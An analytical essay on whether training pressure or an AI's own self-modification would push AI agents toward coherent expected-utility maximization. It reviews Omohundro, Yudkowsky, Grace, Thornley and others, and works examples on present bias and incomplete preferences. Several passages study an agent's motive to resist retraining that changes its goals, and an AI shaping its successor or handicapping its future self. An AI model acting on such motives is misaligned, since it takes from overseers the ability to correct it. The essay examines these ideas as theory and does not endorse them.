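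His 2008 talk is more mixed. Omohundro said that adversaries push an agent towards rational behaviour because they have an incentive to find its irrationalities and take its money, and that natural selection does the same to species. He then contrasted these rivals with an AI that examines itself, as described earlier. Immediately afterwards, he invited the audience to "proceed on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational".

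Traders and predators provide no evidence for that assumption. A species can lose a wasteful reflex because the animals that have it die young, without any animal wanting to be rational. The assumption depends entirely on what he had said about self-examination. He had just said it and had distinguished the two routes himself, so the talk doesn't conflate them. A listener who mainly remembers the greedy adversaries could still think they support more of the argument than they do.

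By 2011 Omohundro was describing both causes in the same way. In his slides for *Minds Making Minds* (2011), evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, economies shape corporations to maximize profit, AI researchers shape AI systems to behave beneficially, and self-improving AI systems shape themselves to serve their goals. He then models a rational "shaper" that chooses, from the systems it could build within limits of space and time, the one that maximizes expected utility.

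In this model, the shaper is already coherent, although the description makes an engineer and a self-improving AI seem to be doing the same job. An engineer with consistent aims may well build consistent software. The taxi agent has circular preferences, so it is not a rational shaper, and the model doesn't predict what it would do if it redesigned itself. The model therefore fits a designer, or a system that is already coherent, much better than an incoherent system that has yet to repair itself.

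Two years later, Omohundro (2013) began his argument in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* with the people who build AI. He argued that military and economic pressures drive the development of autonomous systems, and that designers will want these systems to act approximately rationally. In *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, Omohundro (2014) reported that the 2013 paper had become the most downloaded in its journal's history.

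An excerpt from the preprint of *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) uses Israel's missile defence system, Iron Dome, to explain the designers' motive. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 each, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. The system that controls the weapons has to weigh the expected harm from the rocket against the $100,000 cost of stopping it.

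To add numbers to the example, suppose the controller weighs these inconsistently. It spends $100,000 to prevent an expected $50,000 of damage in one town, and on the same day declines to spend $100,000 to prevent an expected $300,000 of damage in another. Moving that interception to the second town would prevent an expected $250,000 more damage at no extra cost. The designers have a reason to correct this whether or not the controller could ever notice it. Omohundro concluded that when a task matters enough, its designers will want a system whose choices are consistent, and will therefore make it an expected-utility maximizer.

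This is a selection argument, and a fairly persuasive one within its limits. Omohundro acknowledged that designers can only approximate the ideal. Calculating the best action in the straightforward way takes on the order of *N* × *Sᴺ* × *Aᴺ* steps, where *N* is the number of moments at which the system acts, *S* the number of things it might sense at each moment, and *A* the number of actions it could take. With ten of each, that is 10²¹ steps.

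Omohundro expected the approximation to improve as computing resources grew, with designs progressing from fixed responses through learning and deliberation to self-improvement and finally full rationality. Weaker systems might be unable to act on all their motivations at first, but they would be driven to gain resources and improve themselves until they could. The explanation has now shifted from the designers, who made the controller consistent, to the system, which makes the later improvements itself. *Rational agents have universal drives*, another excerpt from the same paper, treats a system's remaining irrationalities as opportunities for self-improvement, so the system works to remove them.

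The two halves could form a legitimate sequence in which designers build a roughly rational system that then perfects itself, but they need an argument to connect them. A controller that can only fire or hold fire can still trade missiles against damage consistently. The designers' reason for wanting consistent firing decisions is not a reason to give the controller a model of its own code or let it redesign itself. Omohundro could answer that a powerful enough system would find ways to redesign itself anyway, but that is his argument from 2007 and 2008, and the designers' motives don't strengthen it. This paper supports the charge of conflation better than any other text considered here.

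### Four causes in one passage

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which Bales attributes to Yudkowsky and dates to 2015, has the fullest mixture of causes. Within a few paragraphs, it lists the four mentioned earlier: self-modification by the agent's shifting drives, programmers' objections, reinforcement and a fitness criterion. Only self-modification belongs to the reflection route.

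Yudkowsky groups all four as optimization pressures, and argues that one can expect them to eliminate such waste without knowing in advance which of them will apply. He adds that the pressure must be strong and general enough, and that removing the incoherence must take only a reasonable amount of computation. The advantage of this deliberate abstraction is that nobody needs to know which process will produce advanced AI if every process that could plausibly do so would stop the taxi rides.

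The four pressures don't all measure waste in the same way. Programmers object to the fares "from their own perspective", as Yudkowsky puts it, while in the argument from drives the fares are waste because the agent loses money that it wanted. In the taxi story everyone dislikes losing $150, so the difference doesn't show. But suppose that a taxi firm writes the booking software and gives it away to customers. The firm gains $150 every time a customer's software goes round the circle, so its programmers now have a motive to preserve the circular preferences, though the customer might complain or the software might correct itself.

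Later in the article, Yudkowsky separates the causes himself. He considers a kind of outside optimization that is strong enough to produce a highly advanced agent but sure to overlook some particular form of incoherence. He says this would be a loophole in his argument only if the agent's own internal optimization also tolerated that incoherence, since otherwise the agent would modify itself to remove it.

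Another of Arbital's examples shows why outside optimization might miss something. It uses a well-known inconsistency in human choices, the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Most people also prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. An agent that has both preferences can lose money as follows:

1. A switch is set to A, which gives the agent a 10% chance of $1 million. The agent pays a penny to move it to B, which gives a 9% chance of $5 million.
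2. Someone rolls a ten-sided die. Nine times out of ten the result rules out any prize, whichever way the switch is set.
3. One time in ten, the agent can still win. Position A now guarantees $1 million, and position B gives a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

The agent could have left the switch alone and received the same result, whether a prize or nothing, without paying. It always loses at least a penny, and loses 1.1 cents on average.

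Suppose a developer tries to train this habit away by scoring the agent on the money it ends up with. The habit costs about a penny per run, while luck makes the winnings vary by hundreds of thousands of dollars between runs. If the developer compared separate runs with and without the habit, they would need roughly 10¹⁵ of each before the difference in average winnings was as large as the typical error from luck. Replaying the same dice rolls with and without the habit would reveal the loss immediately, but the developer would first have to think of doing that. An agent that can reason about its own future choices could find the loss without any runs.

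In a case like this, reflection can correct an incoherence that selection has missed. It might still fail to, because an agent may not think a penny is worth the trouble. Yudkowsky also accepts that advanced agents might keep incoherences that do them no damage.

Yudkowsky also concedes that a powerful system might be incoherent if nobody has optimized it very thoroughly. For example, someone might run a fixed set of known algorithms on a great deal of computing power and prevent the resulting system from optimizing itself or creating other agents. Both kinds of pressure would then be weak, since the algorithms stay fixed and the system can't improve on them. Large language models are not a clear example. Developers do use enormous computing power, but training also adjusts a model's parameters very heavily, which is the kind of external optimization he has in mind.

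One implication Yudkowsky lists is that anyone trying to build an incoherent agent on purpose would have to contend with both the pressures that produce it and those it might apply to itself or to agents it creates. The article as a whole therefore does not confuse selection with reflection. Its weakness is that he never estimates how strong either of them is, so a reader can't tell how much weaker the prediction would be if one of them failed.

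### Grace's three routes

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, asks directly how an argument about coherence could affect an actual AI system, and names three main routes:

- Self-reform: the agent has an incentive to reform its own incoherent preferences.
- Production: whatever gives rise to the agent, such as explicit design or selection for success, tends to make it more coherent.
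- Competition: coherent agents have some advantage over incoherent ones.

Production and competition both belong to the selection route, in this report's terms. Grace says she will concentrate on self-reform "for simplicity", expecting the other two to be similar, and adds that she hasn't thought them through. This is a candid way to narrow a short essay, but readers may apply her conclusions to systems that never reform themselves, so it matters whether the other two really are similar.

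One of Grace's examples supports this. An assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, which wastes $52 a year on morning classes they can't attend. If the program's goal is to save the user money, it has a reason to change how it makes these decisions. In a note, Grace observes that the program's makers and users would have similar incentives if they also want money and can alter the program.

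Two other examples point the other way. In one, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but the second couple has a conflict to resolve and will probably drive off eventually. Grace uses this to answer the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had argued that any behaviour can count as coherent. She replies that an agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to change even when its behaviour looks consistent from outside.

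That reply works well for self-reform, but it is much less clear that it works for training, which responds to what a system does. A training process that rewarded cars for staying parked would reward both couples, and one that rewarded cars for reaching the sea would penalize both. Training would treat the couples differently only once the conflict had begun to affect how they drove.

In the other example, an AI values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. Its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Grace points out that the AI can consistently care which day it is, so it isn't incoherent and faces no obvious internal pressure to change. But its owner has a reason to change it, because together they have done worse than they could have.

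The two routes may also leave the agent with different preferences. Grace guesses that an agent reformed for coherence will usually resemble its earlier self, only with less internal conflict. For example, an agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen might settle on twelve. This is plausible if the agent reforms itself, since it starts from what it already wants. A developer doesn't have that reason to preserve the agent's old preferences, and may retrain it to want whatever the company finds useful.

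Grace is also unsure about self-reform, the route she chose for its simplicity. In another note she says it isn't clear that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights, and that she is assuming it does. A defender who doubts this assumption can avoid it by arguing from makers who dislike waste, but then has to show separately that Grace's conclusions about self-reform apply to what the makers do.

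Sceptics can also confuse the two routes. Grace cites humans, who are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, as evidence that the forces for coherence are limited. Much of that history is biological and cultural evolution, so it is better evidence about selection than about software that can edit itself. People do reflect on their preferences, which makes the example relevant to both routes, but they have poor access to their own workings. Grace acknowledges the difficulty, cautioning that computers have sometimes done quickly what took humans far longer, and that the strength of these forces depends on how hard it is to reform.

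### Development pressure in later work

In a footnote, Bales sets out the older argument from self-modification. It holds that AI consists of code and so can modify itself more easily than humans can, and that advanced systems will usually have an incentive to do so to avoid exploitation, so we should expect them to modify themselves. Bales sets this argument aside in favor of development pressure, and he is more explicit than the other writers here about changing the cause.

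His scepticism nevertheless goes further than his argument. He doubts that any argument shows that advanced AI will completely avoid exploitation, but he discusses the argument from self-modification only in a footnote. Part of his case also applies to self-modification, because a system deciding whether to repair itself would face some of the same trade-offs as its developers. Other parts apply less well. For example, he points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can give a board circular preferences, and that such companies still do well in ruthless markets. This is mainly evidence about competition, and it bears on reflection only to the extent that boards could change their voting rules and choose not to.

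Reflection comes back into Bales's argument when he considers an AI that develops its own successor. Suppose the taxi agent, which prefers Berkeley to San Jose, designs a replacement without its circular preferences by making it prefer San Jose to Berkeley. The replacement will pay to travel from Berkeley to San Jose, and the original agent will think it has paid to end up somewhere worse. The original therefore has a reason not to make its successor coherent, if it cares where the successor ends up. Bales counts this as a drawback of optimizing for coherence, though human developers who don't share the AI's circular preferences would have no reason to mind it. The more AI takes over development, the harder it will be to discuss development pressure without asking what the AI wants.

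The most recent of these texts is *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians to work on AI safety. Levine states the representation theorem and then asks separately why anyone should expect agents to behave as if they maximize expected utility. He answers that circular preferences cost an agent money, so competition may over time select for agents that fit the model, even if nobody designed them to. He adds that developers mostly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which gives the agents an explicit objective, a numerical reward. He doesn't appeal to self-modification in this answer.

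Reinforcement learning gives weaker support here than competition does, because a consistent scoring rule doesn't guarantee a consistent agent. In the earlier training example, the score ranked every journey consistently from the first run, when the agent was still taking taxis at random. Levine himself warns in a footnote that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own utility function, especially in situations that differ from its training.

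Omohundro in 2007 and Levine in 2026 reach similar conclusions by appealing to entirely different causes. If both arguments work, the conclusion is more secure. But Levine's argument does not support Omohundro's more striking prediction that a system will seek out faults nobody has exploited.

### Either cause might be enough

A defender can reply that the argument was always that either training or the system itself will remove the incoherence, and that it doesn't matter which. Writers who name several causes may also be answering several doubts. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument, because what he says depends on what the other person doubts.

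Arbital's loophole clause comes close to stating the disjunction outright. For any particular incoherence, let *m* be the probability that outside pressure misses it, and let *t* be the probability that the agent tolerates it, given that outside pressure has missed it. Then

P(the incoherence survives) = *m* × *t*

If *m* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.5, the incoherence has a 15% chance of surviving, half the chance it would have under outside pressure alone. This is why the disjunction is attractive even to someone who thinks neither cause is reliable.

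However, *t* covers only the faults that outside pressure has missed, and an agent may be least likely to correct these. Neither a developer nor the agent has a reason to correct a harmless fault. An agent that never suffered a certain kind of loss in training may also have learned nothing that helps it recognize that loss. If *t* is 0.9 for faults like these, their chance of survival is 27%, and the backup has made very little difference. The Allais switch is a more favorable case, because the features that hide the loss from a scoring process don't hide it from an agent that can reason.

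An argument that one of two things will happen also supports only the conclusions that follow from both. If training produces coherence only in familiar situations and reflection produces it everywhere, then knowing that one or the other will happen supports coherence only in familiar situations. To get the broader conclusion, a defender has to show that training also produces coherence everywhere, or that reflection will very probably occur.

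None of these writers shows this. Omohundro argues for the broad conclusion, but only through reflection. Bales defends a modest version of the selection route and leaves the question of self-modification open. Yudkowsky, on Arbital, and Grace both name the two causes, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how strong either one is, and Grace says that nobody knows.

### One cause might produce the other

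The argument could instead describe a sequence in which training selects systems with a general tendency to remove their own incoherence, and those systems then correct faults that training never touched. Developers look for programs that can do many different things, and a program that learned to look for conflicts among its own steps could use that one skill everywhere instead of learning a separate repair for every wasteful habit. If training favors the general skill, selection produces reflection, and evidence about training is also evidence about self-repair.

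This would fully answer the charge of conflation by supplying the missing connection. It also requires more than the disjunction does. Training has to favor a general tendency over a collection of particular habits. That tendency has to extend from the system's plans to its preferences. The system also has to be able and willing to change its own preferences or its successor's.

The step from plans to preferences is the hardest. A travel program might learn to check every itinerary and delete any trip that ends where it began. This would remove waste from its plans but leave its preferences unchanged. Asked to choose between two cities at a time, it might still choose Paris over Rome, Rome over Madrid, and Madrid over Paris. To repair its preferences, it would have to change what it is planning for, and being good at planning doesn't obviously give it a reason to do that. A defender would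 need evidence that a sufficiently general skill at finding conflicts would extend from itineraries to preferences.

Each requirement also lowers the probability of the whole sequence. To use invented numbers, if training produces the general tendency with probability 0.8, the tendency then extends to preferences with probability 0.5, and the system then carries out the repair with probability 0.5, all three happen 20% of the time. In the disjunction, by contrast, a second cause can only add to the chance of coherence.

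Yudkowsky comes closest to defending the beginning of the sequence, in his remarks to Ngo about training that makes the parts of an agent locally coherent and about skills that carry over from red cars to blue ones. Omohundro's own sequence goes from designers who want rational systems to systems that improve themselves, but he relies on his earlier argument to connect the two. Neither argues specifically that a system trained to remove conflicts from its plans would go on to remove them from its preferences.

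The choice of version affects what developers could do. If a laboratory could reliably stop a system from modifying itself or influencing its successors, then on the disjunctive version this would remove only one of the two causes of coherence, because training might still make the system coherent. On the sequential version, it would prevent the last step, and any incoherence left by training would remain.

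## How the two routes can produce different agents: a worked example

Training and self-repair could each make an AI coherent, but what the AI ends up wanting could depend on which process did it. A time-inconsistent agent shows this better than the taxi example, where nearly any standard counts the $150 spent on a trip back to Berkeley as waste. Such an agent makes a plan and later prefers to abandon it, although it has learned nothing new. Whether this change of mind is a mistake depends on whether we judge it by the agent's earlier or later preferences.

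### Two choices between 10 and 15

Suppose an agent counts today's payoff in full and every later payoff at half its value. Economists call this present bias. David Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a formula for it that, without uncertainty, comes to

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

Here Uₜ is the value the agent assigns to a plan on day *t*, and uₜ is the payoff on that day. The factor β shrinks all payoffs after day *t*, and δ shrinks them a little more for each further day of delay. In this example, β = ½ and δ = 1.

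In choice X, the agent decides on day 1 whether to take 10 that day or 15 on day 2. On day 0, both payoffs lie in the future, so it values them at 5 and 7.5 and plans to wait. On day 1, the 10 counts in full while the 15 is still worth 7.5, so it takes the 10.

In choice Y, the agent decides on day 0 between 10 that day and 15 on day 1. It values these at 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10. It never planned to do otherwise.

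Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that economists would call the agent rational on any single day, since it can rank all its options transitively and picks the best. But its ranking changes from one day to the next, and a trader can exploit that. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 10 on day 1. On day 0 it pays 1 to swap this for a ticket that pays 15 on day 2, which looks like a gain of 1.5 after the fee. On day 1 it pays another 1 to swap back, because it would get 9 now after the fee, and it values the 15 due on day 2 at only 7.5. It ends with its original ticket and has lost 2. An agent that foresaw both offers would refuse the first swap and lose nothing, but it would still collect 10 instead of 15.

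### What the agent would do about it

The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described two strategies for someone who notices this problem. One is to precommit, by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to accept that one would not stick to the original plan and choose the best plan one will actually follow.

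On day 0, the agent values waiting in choice X at 7.5 and what it will otherwise get at 5. If it can precommit, it would therefore give up as much as 2.5 that day to bind its later self. If it gave up part of the 15 instead, it would accept a loss of as much as 5, because on day 0 it also counts a day 2 loss at half its size.

The agent would still take the 10 in choice Y. It corrects its future behavior to fit its current preferences, and on day 0 it prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow, so it sees nothing to correct in choice Y.

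The agent fixes one decision by binding itself in choice X. Miller and Yampolskiy describe how an agent that can rewrite its preferences could fix every such decision. It stops weighting payoffs by their distance from the present and permanently keeps the weight it gave each day at the moment of the change. In the example, day 0 has a weight of 1 and every later day has a weight of ½. When day 1 arrives, days 1 and 2 count equally, so the agent waits for the 15 without needing a penalty.

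After this repair, the agent's impatience applies only to day 0. If someone offers it choice Y again on day 5, it will wait. The bias can last longer when the weights fall gradually. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent divides a payoff *t* days away by 1 + *t*. If it freezes those weights on day 0, it will keep preferring 10 on a given day to 11 the next day until day 9, when the two are equal (10/10 and 11/11). It will start waiting on day 10.

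The date of the repair also matters. An agent that gains the power to rewrite itself only on day 1 will freeze that day's weights, 1 for day 1 and ½ for everything after, and take the 10 in choice X. Both repaired agents are consistent after the repair. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a general result: an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if the weights it uses on each later day are a constant multiple of its original weights for the remaining days. Any original weights can meet this condition, so consistency alone doesn't determine which weights the agent should keep.

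The agent need not keep today's list. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski (2012) observes that people sometimes resolve the conflict the other way, by accepting that they will be impatient later and learning to "live in the present". The post suggests that an agent might settle at almost any discount rate, depending on factors other than its wish to be consistent.

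An agent that can foresee its change of mind but can't prevent it can only use consistent planning, which can reduce what it collects. Suppose that on day 0 somebody offers an agent 6 immediately for giving up choice X. An agent that believes it will follow its own plan values choice X at 7.5, declines, and ends up with 10. An agent that foresees its change of mind values choice X at 5 and accepts the 6. With free precommitment, it would have declined and collected 15. The agent that foresees the change but can't prevent it therefore collects the least, even though it chose correctly by its own standard on day 0.

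### What training would do instead

Now suppose a company trains the same agent and scores it on the total payoff over all days. Waiting scores 15 in both choices and taking the early payoff scores 10, so training favors waiting in both, whatever the agent's starting weights.

The company might instead reinforce each decision according to that day's payoff alone. Taking the 10 would then earn 10, and waiting would earn 0, because the 15 arrives a day later and training doesn't credit it to the decision to wait. Training therefore favors the 10 in both choices.

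| Agent | Takes in choice X | Takes in choice Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 10 | 10 |
| Binds itself on day 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Trained on total payoff | 15 | 15 |
| Trained on each day's payoff alone | 10 | 10 |

The agents in the top and bottom rows take the same payoffs but differ in their plans. On day 0, the untrained agent intends to wait in choice X and would pay to make sure that it does. If training has fully shaped its preferences, the agent in the bottom row does not intend to wait and would pay nothing to make sure that it does.

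Most reinforcement learning falls between these two scoring rules. Developers set a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward by γ for each step of delay. With one step between the payoffs, training favors waiting if γ is above ⅔, because 15γ is then more than 10. Even a γ of 0.99 favors 10 now over 15 later once the delay reaches 41 steps. A constant γ doesn't produce reversals like the one in choice X, but it determines how patient the trained agent is. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, notes that discounting also makes learning more stable by reducing error and variance from distant rewards. Developers might therefore lower γ to stabilize training and get a less patient agent, whatever they or the agent originally wanted.

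Training may also change behavior without changing preferences. Strotz supposed that most people are born with something like present bias and that parents and social pressure train them to plan consistently. Some acquire new tastes, and for them precommitment is "never attractive". Others learn only to behave as if they had those tastes. They occasionally splurge or binge, and they still bind themselves when they can. An AI that always waits for the 15 in testing could be either kind. Offering to sell it a binding promise might help show which, since an agent that really weights all days equally has no reason to buy one.

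### Whether time-inconsistent agents do bind themselves

The agent would pay up to 2.5 if it understood its own bias, had a reliable way to bind itself and knew the later payoffs. People often lack at least one of these. Laibson's lecture slides *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) summarize several experiments. When a bank in the Philippines offered some clients a savings account that locked their money away until a chosen date or target, 28.4% accepted. After a year, average balances had risen by 81% among everyone offered the account, relative to a control group. In a laboratory study of unpleasant work, 48 of 80 subjects agreed to bind themselves to an earlier plan, but most would not pay to do it.

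Outside experiments, Laibson found few products that people buy purely to restrict themselves. In the paper based on the lecture, his examples include software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. One explanation is that many people are naive about their bias. They expect to carry out today's plan tomorrow, so they see no need to restrict themselves.

Strotz gave another explanation, which would apply even to someone with perfect self-knowledge. A promise that can't be broken is a liability if circumstances change. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the 15 in choice X will fall through, and that the agent will learn on day 1 whether it will. On day 0, a binding promise to wait is then worth 0.8 × 7.5 = 6, only 1 more than the unbound choice. If the chance is above one in three, the promise is worth less than the unbound choice. Laibson's *Why Don't Present-Biased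 Agents Make Commitments?* (2015) reached a similar conclusion from a model of procrastination, in which the drawbacks of commitment often exceed the benefits that people perceive.

A machine with a good model of itself might be less naive than people, but it would face the same loss of flexibility. It could reduce this loss by changing its weights instead of its options, since an agent that counts days 1 and 2 equally can still take the 10 when it learns that the 15 is no longer available. If it can't change its weights, it may use cruder methods. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI could make its future self less intelligent, or restrict its future self's information, so that it would later do better to trust the old plan than its own judgement. Training for performance would tend to penalize an AI for doing this.

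### How the routes differ

| | Selection route | Reflection route |
|---|---|---|
| Whose standard defines a loss | That of the developers' score, or of whatever decides which systems survive | The system's own, at the time of the repair |
| What the system must be able to do | Vary its behaviour so that training has something to reinforce | Foresee its later choices, and bind or change the self that will make them |
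| Which situations it covers | Those where the fault lowers the score, and others similar enough for the training to carry over | Any the system can foresee, including ones it has never met |
| When the pressure stops | When the fault no longer affects the score, or training ends | When no further repair seems worth its cost to the system |
| What survives of the starting preferences | Whatever the score rewards or leaves alone | The weights the system had when it made the repair, including any bias in them |

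Programs that play games illustrate the limit on coverage. Many search a fixed number of moves ahead and ignore everything beyond that, which is a time-inconsistent way to plan. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an environment where an agent that plans this way receives nothing. The agent can collect ½ now, ⅔ at the next step, ¾ at the step after, and so on, but it can collect only once. If it looks only one step ahead, it always plans to collect at the next step and never does. They add that this kind of planning seems rarely to cause serious trouble in practice, presumably because most strategic games don't reward delay in that way. Developers who judge such a program by its games therefore have little reason to correct the fault, though a program that could examine its own planning might still find it.

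The bottom row of the table matters most if both routes operate on one system. If training on total payoff fully changes the agent's weights, the agent has no present bias left to repair and will wait in both choices. If the agent instead rewrites itself on day 0, it counts all later days equally, so later training on total payoff would only reinforce what it already wants. Training on each day's payoff alone would push it to take 10 over 15, a loss by its new standard, and it would have the motive Omohundro described for resisting a change to its goals. An agent that froze Miller and Yampolskiy's gradually falling weights on day 0 would have that motive to resist even training on total payoff, because it still prefers 10 on day 5 to 11 on day 6.

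### Where the routes agree

This example doesn't show that selection and reflection usually lead to different agents. In choice X, training on total payoff and self-repair on day 0 both lead to an agent that takes the 15. The two routes agree on every choice between payoffs that all come after day 0, because on day 0 the agent values each of them at half, which leaves their order unchanged. A company could also make the routes agree in both choices by scoring payoffs with the agent's own day-0 weights, though it has no obvious reason to do so.

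It is also uncertain how often AI systems will have preferences like these. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a utility function that emerges unpredictably from an AI's code will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, since most ways of discounting the future are. But they count the possible discount functions without considering which ones training is likely to produce, and developers usually train with a constant discount factor.

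In an example from Laibson's 2018 lecture, the two routes lead people to the same result. A worker chooses an effort *e*, which lowers utility by *e*²/2 immediately and raises it by *e* in the next period. With present bias of β = ½, the worker plans an effort of 1 for tomorrow but then works at ½. A worker who foresees this will look for an employer with strict deadlines. Workers who don't foresee it, but who choose employers by how well existing staff have fared, will compare *e* − *e*²/2 across firms. This is 0.375 where people work at ½ and 0.5 where deadlines hold them to 1. Firms with deadlines will therefore attract both kinds of worker, although the deadlines change only the workers' behavior, not their present bias.

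## Whether avoiding sure losses requires maximizing expected utility

Both routes assume that an agent can avoid sure losses only by behaving as an expected-utility maximizer. If another way of choosing also avoids sure losses, training or self-repair could produce that instead.

### What the cited theorems establish

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that writers on AI risk have cited a theorem that doesn't exist. The supposed theorem is that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least some situation. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, staying in Berkeley dominates paying for three taxi rides that end back in Berkeley.

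Thornley goes through the theorems that these writers cite and finds that each lacks something the argument needs.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms act as expected-utility maximizers | Losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose credences break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | Preferences |
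| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Losses and preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | Agents with incomplete or intransitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that avoiding sure losses requires maximizing expected utility, because it is about domination. But its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent without such preferences will lose anything. In a 2007 appendix, Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley objects that Omohundro overlooked completeness and assumed that preferences without cycles must rank every pair of options.

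Several commenters disliked the title. One, habryka, compared it to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions sometimes fail. He added that hardly anyone believes advanced AI must satisfy the axioms perfectly, since a very powerful system might violate them in some trivial case that never comes up. Thornley replied that people may use "coherence theorem" as they like, but that on any definition the argument either has a false premise or is invalid. He also denied relying on cases that never come up, since he claims that some agents violate the axioms and would still avoid dominated strategies in every case.

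### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley's example of such an agent has incomplete preferences, meaning that it neither ranks some pairs of options nor regards them as equally good. In his illustration, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they regarded the two as equally good, they would prefer the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

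A gap seems to expose the agent to a money pump, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang:

1. The agent has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange, and the agent, having no preference, accepts.
2. The trader then offers the egg without the dollar in exchange for the album. Again the agent has no preference, and again it accepts.

It now has only the egg, although it could have kept both the egg and the dollar. An agent that thought the album exactly as good as the egg and the dollar together would prefer the album to the egg alone, so it would have refused the second trade.

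But the agent's preferences permit these trades but don't require them. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. It still has no preference between the album and the egg, so refusing doesn't go against anything it wants.

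Thornley proves that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the agent gives up X and must then choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must take Z. Taking Z would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw both options would not have given up X to reach them.

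If this is right, it also weakens the arguments for other axioms. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences is not an expected-utility maximizer, and those arguments can't show that it must satisfy the other axioms either.

### Whether the past should matter

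Gustafsson's book also contains a stronger money pump for completeness, in which the agent's preferences compel it towards a loss at every step. According to Thornley, it depends on the principle that only the options an agent can still reach affect whether its choice is rational. By the second trade, the agent can no longer get the dollar, so swapping the album for the egg alone can't be irrational. But the two trades together are irrational, and Gustafsson holds that an irrational series must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first trade must be irrational. He infers that, in general, an agent must keep an option if giving it up leads to a choice between a worse version of it and something the agent doesn't rank against either.

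Thornley answers that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while the argument about AI needs a prediction. The corresponding prediction would be that an advanced system's choices won't depend on options it has turned down. Any system that follows Thornley's rule falsifies this prediction, and systems have a reason to follow the rule because it prevents the loss.

One commenter thought the requirement implausible even as a standard of rationality. Suppose someone has no preference between apples and bananas. Under the requirement, they must take a banana now rather than go on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, because they might end up with the worse banana. But they could avoid that by choosing the apple. The commenter suspected that the requirement seems plausible because people think of a gap in preferences as a tie, which a small risk could break.

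Gustafsson's principle has some appeal, since it seems odd to refuse an egg because of a dollar that is gone either way. But it is weak as a prediction about AI, because a program can easily store a list of the options it has turned down and use that list to decide between options it doesn't rank.

### Whether the gap disappears in practice

The commenter Charlie Steiner argued instead that an agent with gaps in its preferences and a memory of its past choices will look from outside as though its preferences were complete. Once it has given up the egg and a dollar for the album, it refuses the egg alone, as an agent that preferred the album would. After enough trades, its past choices might determine every later one.

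Thornley accepts that a sufficiently wide variety of past decisions would have this effect, but he thinks it might take a very long time or never happen. For instance, an agent that has refused the egg by itself can still accept the egg with two dollars.

Another commenter, Lucius, went further, arguing that decision theory concerns only what an agent does, so an agent whose behaviour fits a utility function has complete preferences in the only relevant sense. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that trades ice creams in a circle. Like the taxi rides, the trades are a waste if the agent cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. The coherence argument is supposed to predict whether the agent will change, so it needs an assumption about what the agent's preferences cover. Given that assumption, an observer can find gaps in those preferences by adding a dollar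 to one option and watching what the agent chooses.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, examined formally how far an agent's past choices could fill the gaps in its preferences. He describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay, because it might choose the water next time.

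In Petersen's analysis, gaps can close when an agent discovers options it had never considered. But he proves that some gaps remain when there are no chance events, the options fall into separate groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. However many bales and buckets the mule discovers, it still has no preference between the best bale and the best bucket. With three such groups, at least three options stay unranked against one another.

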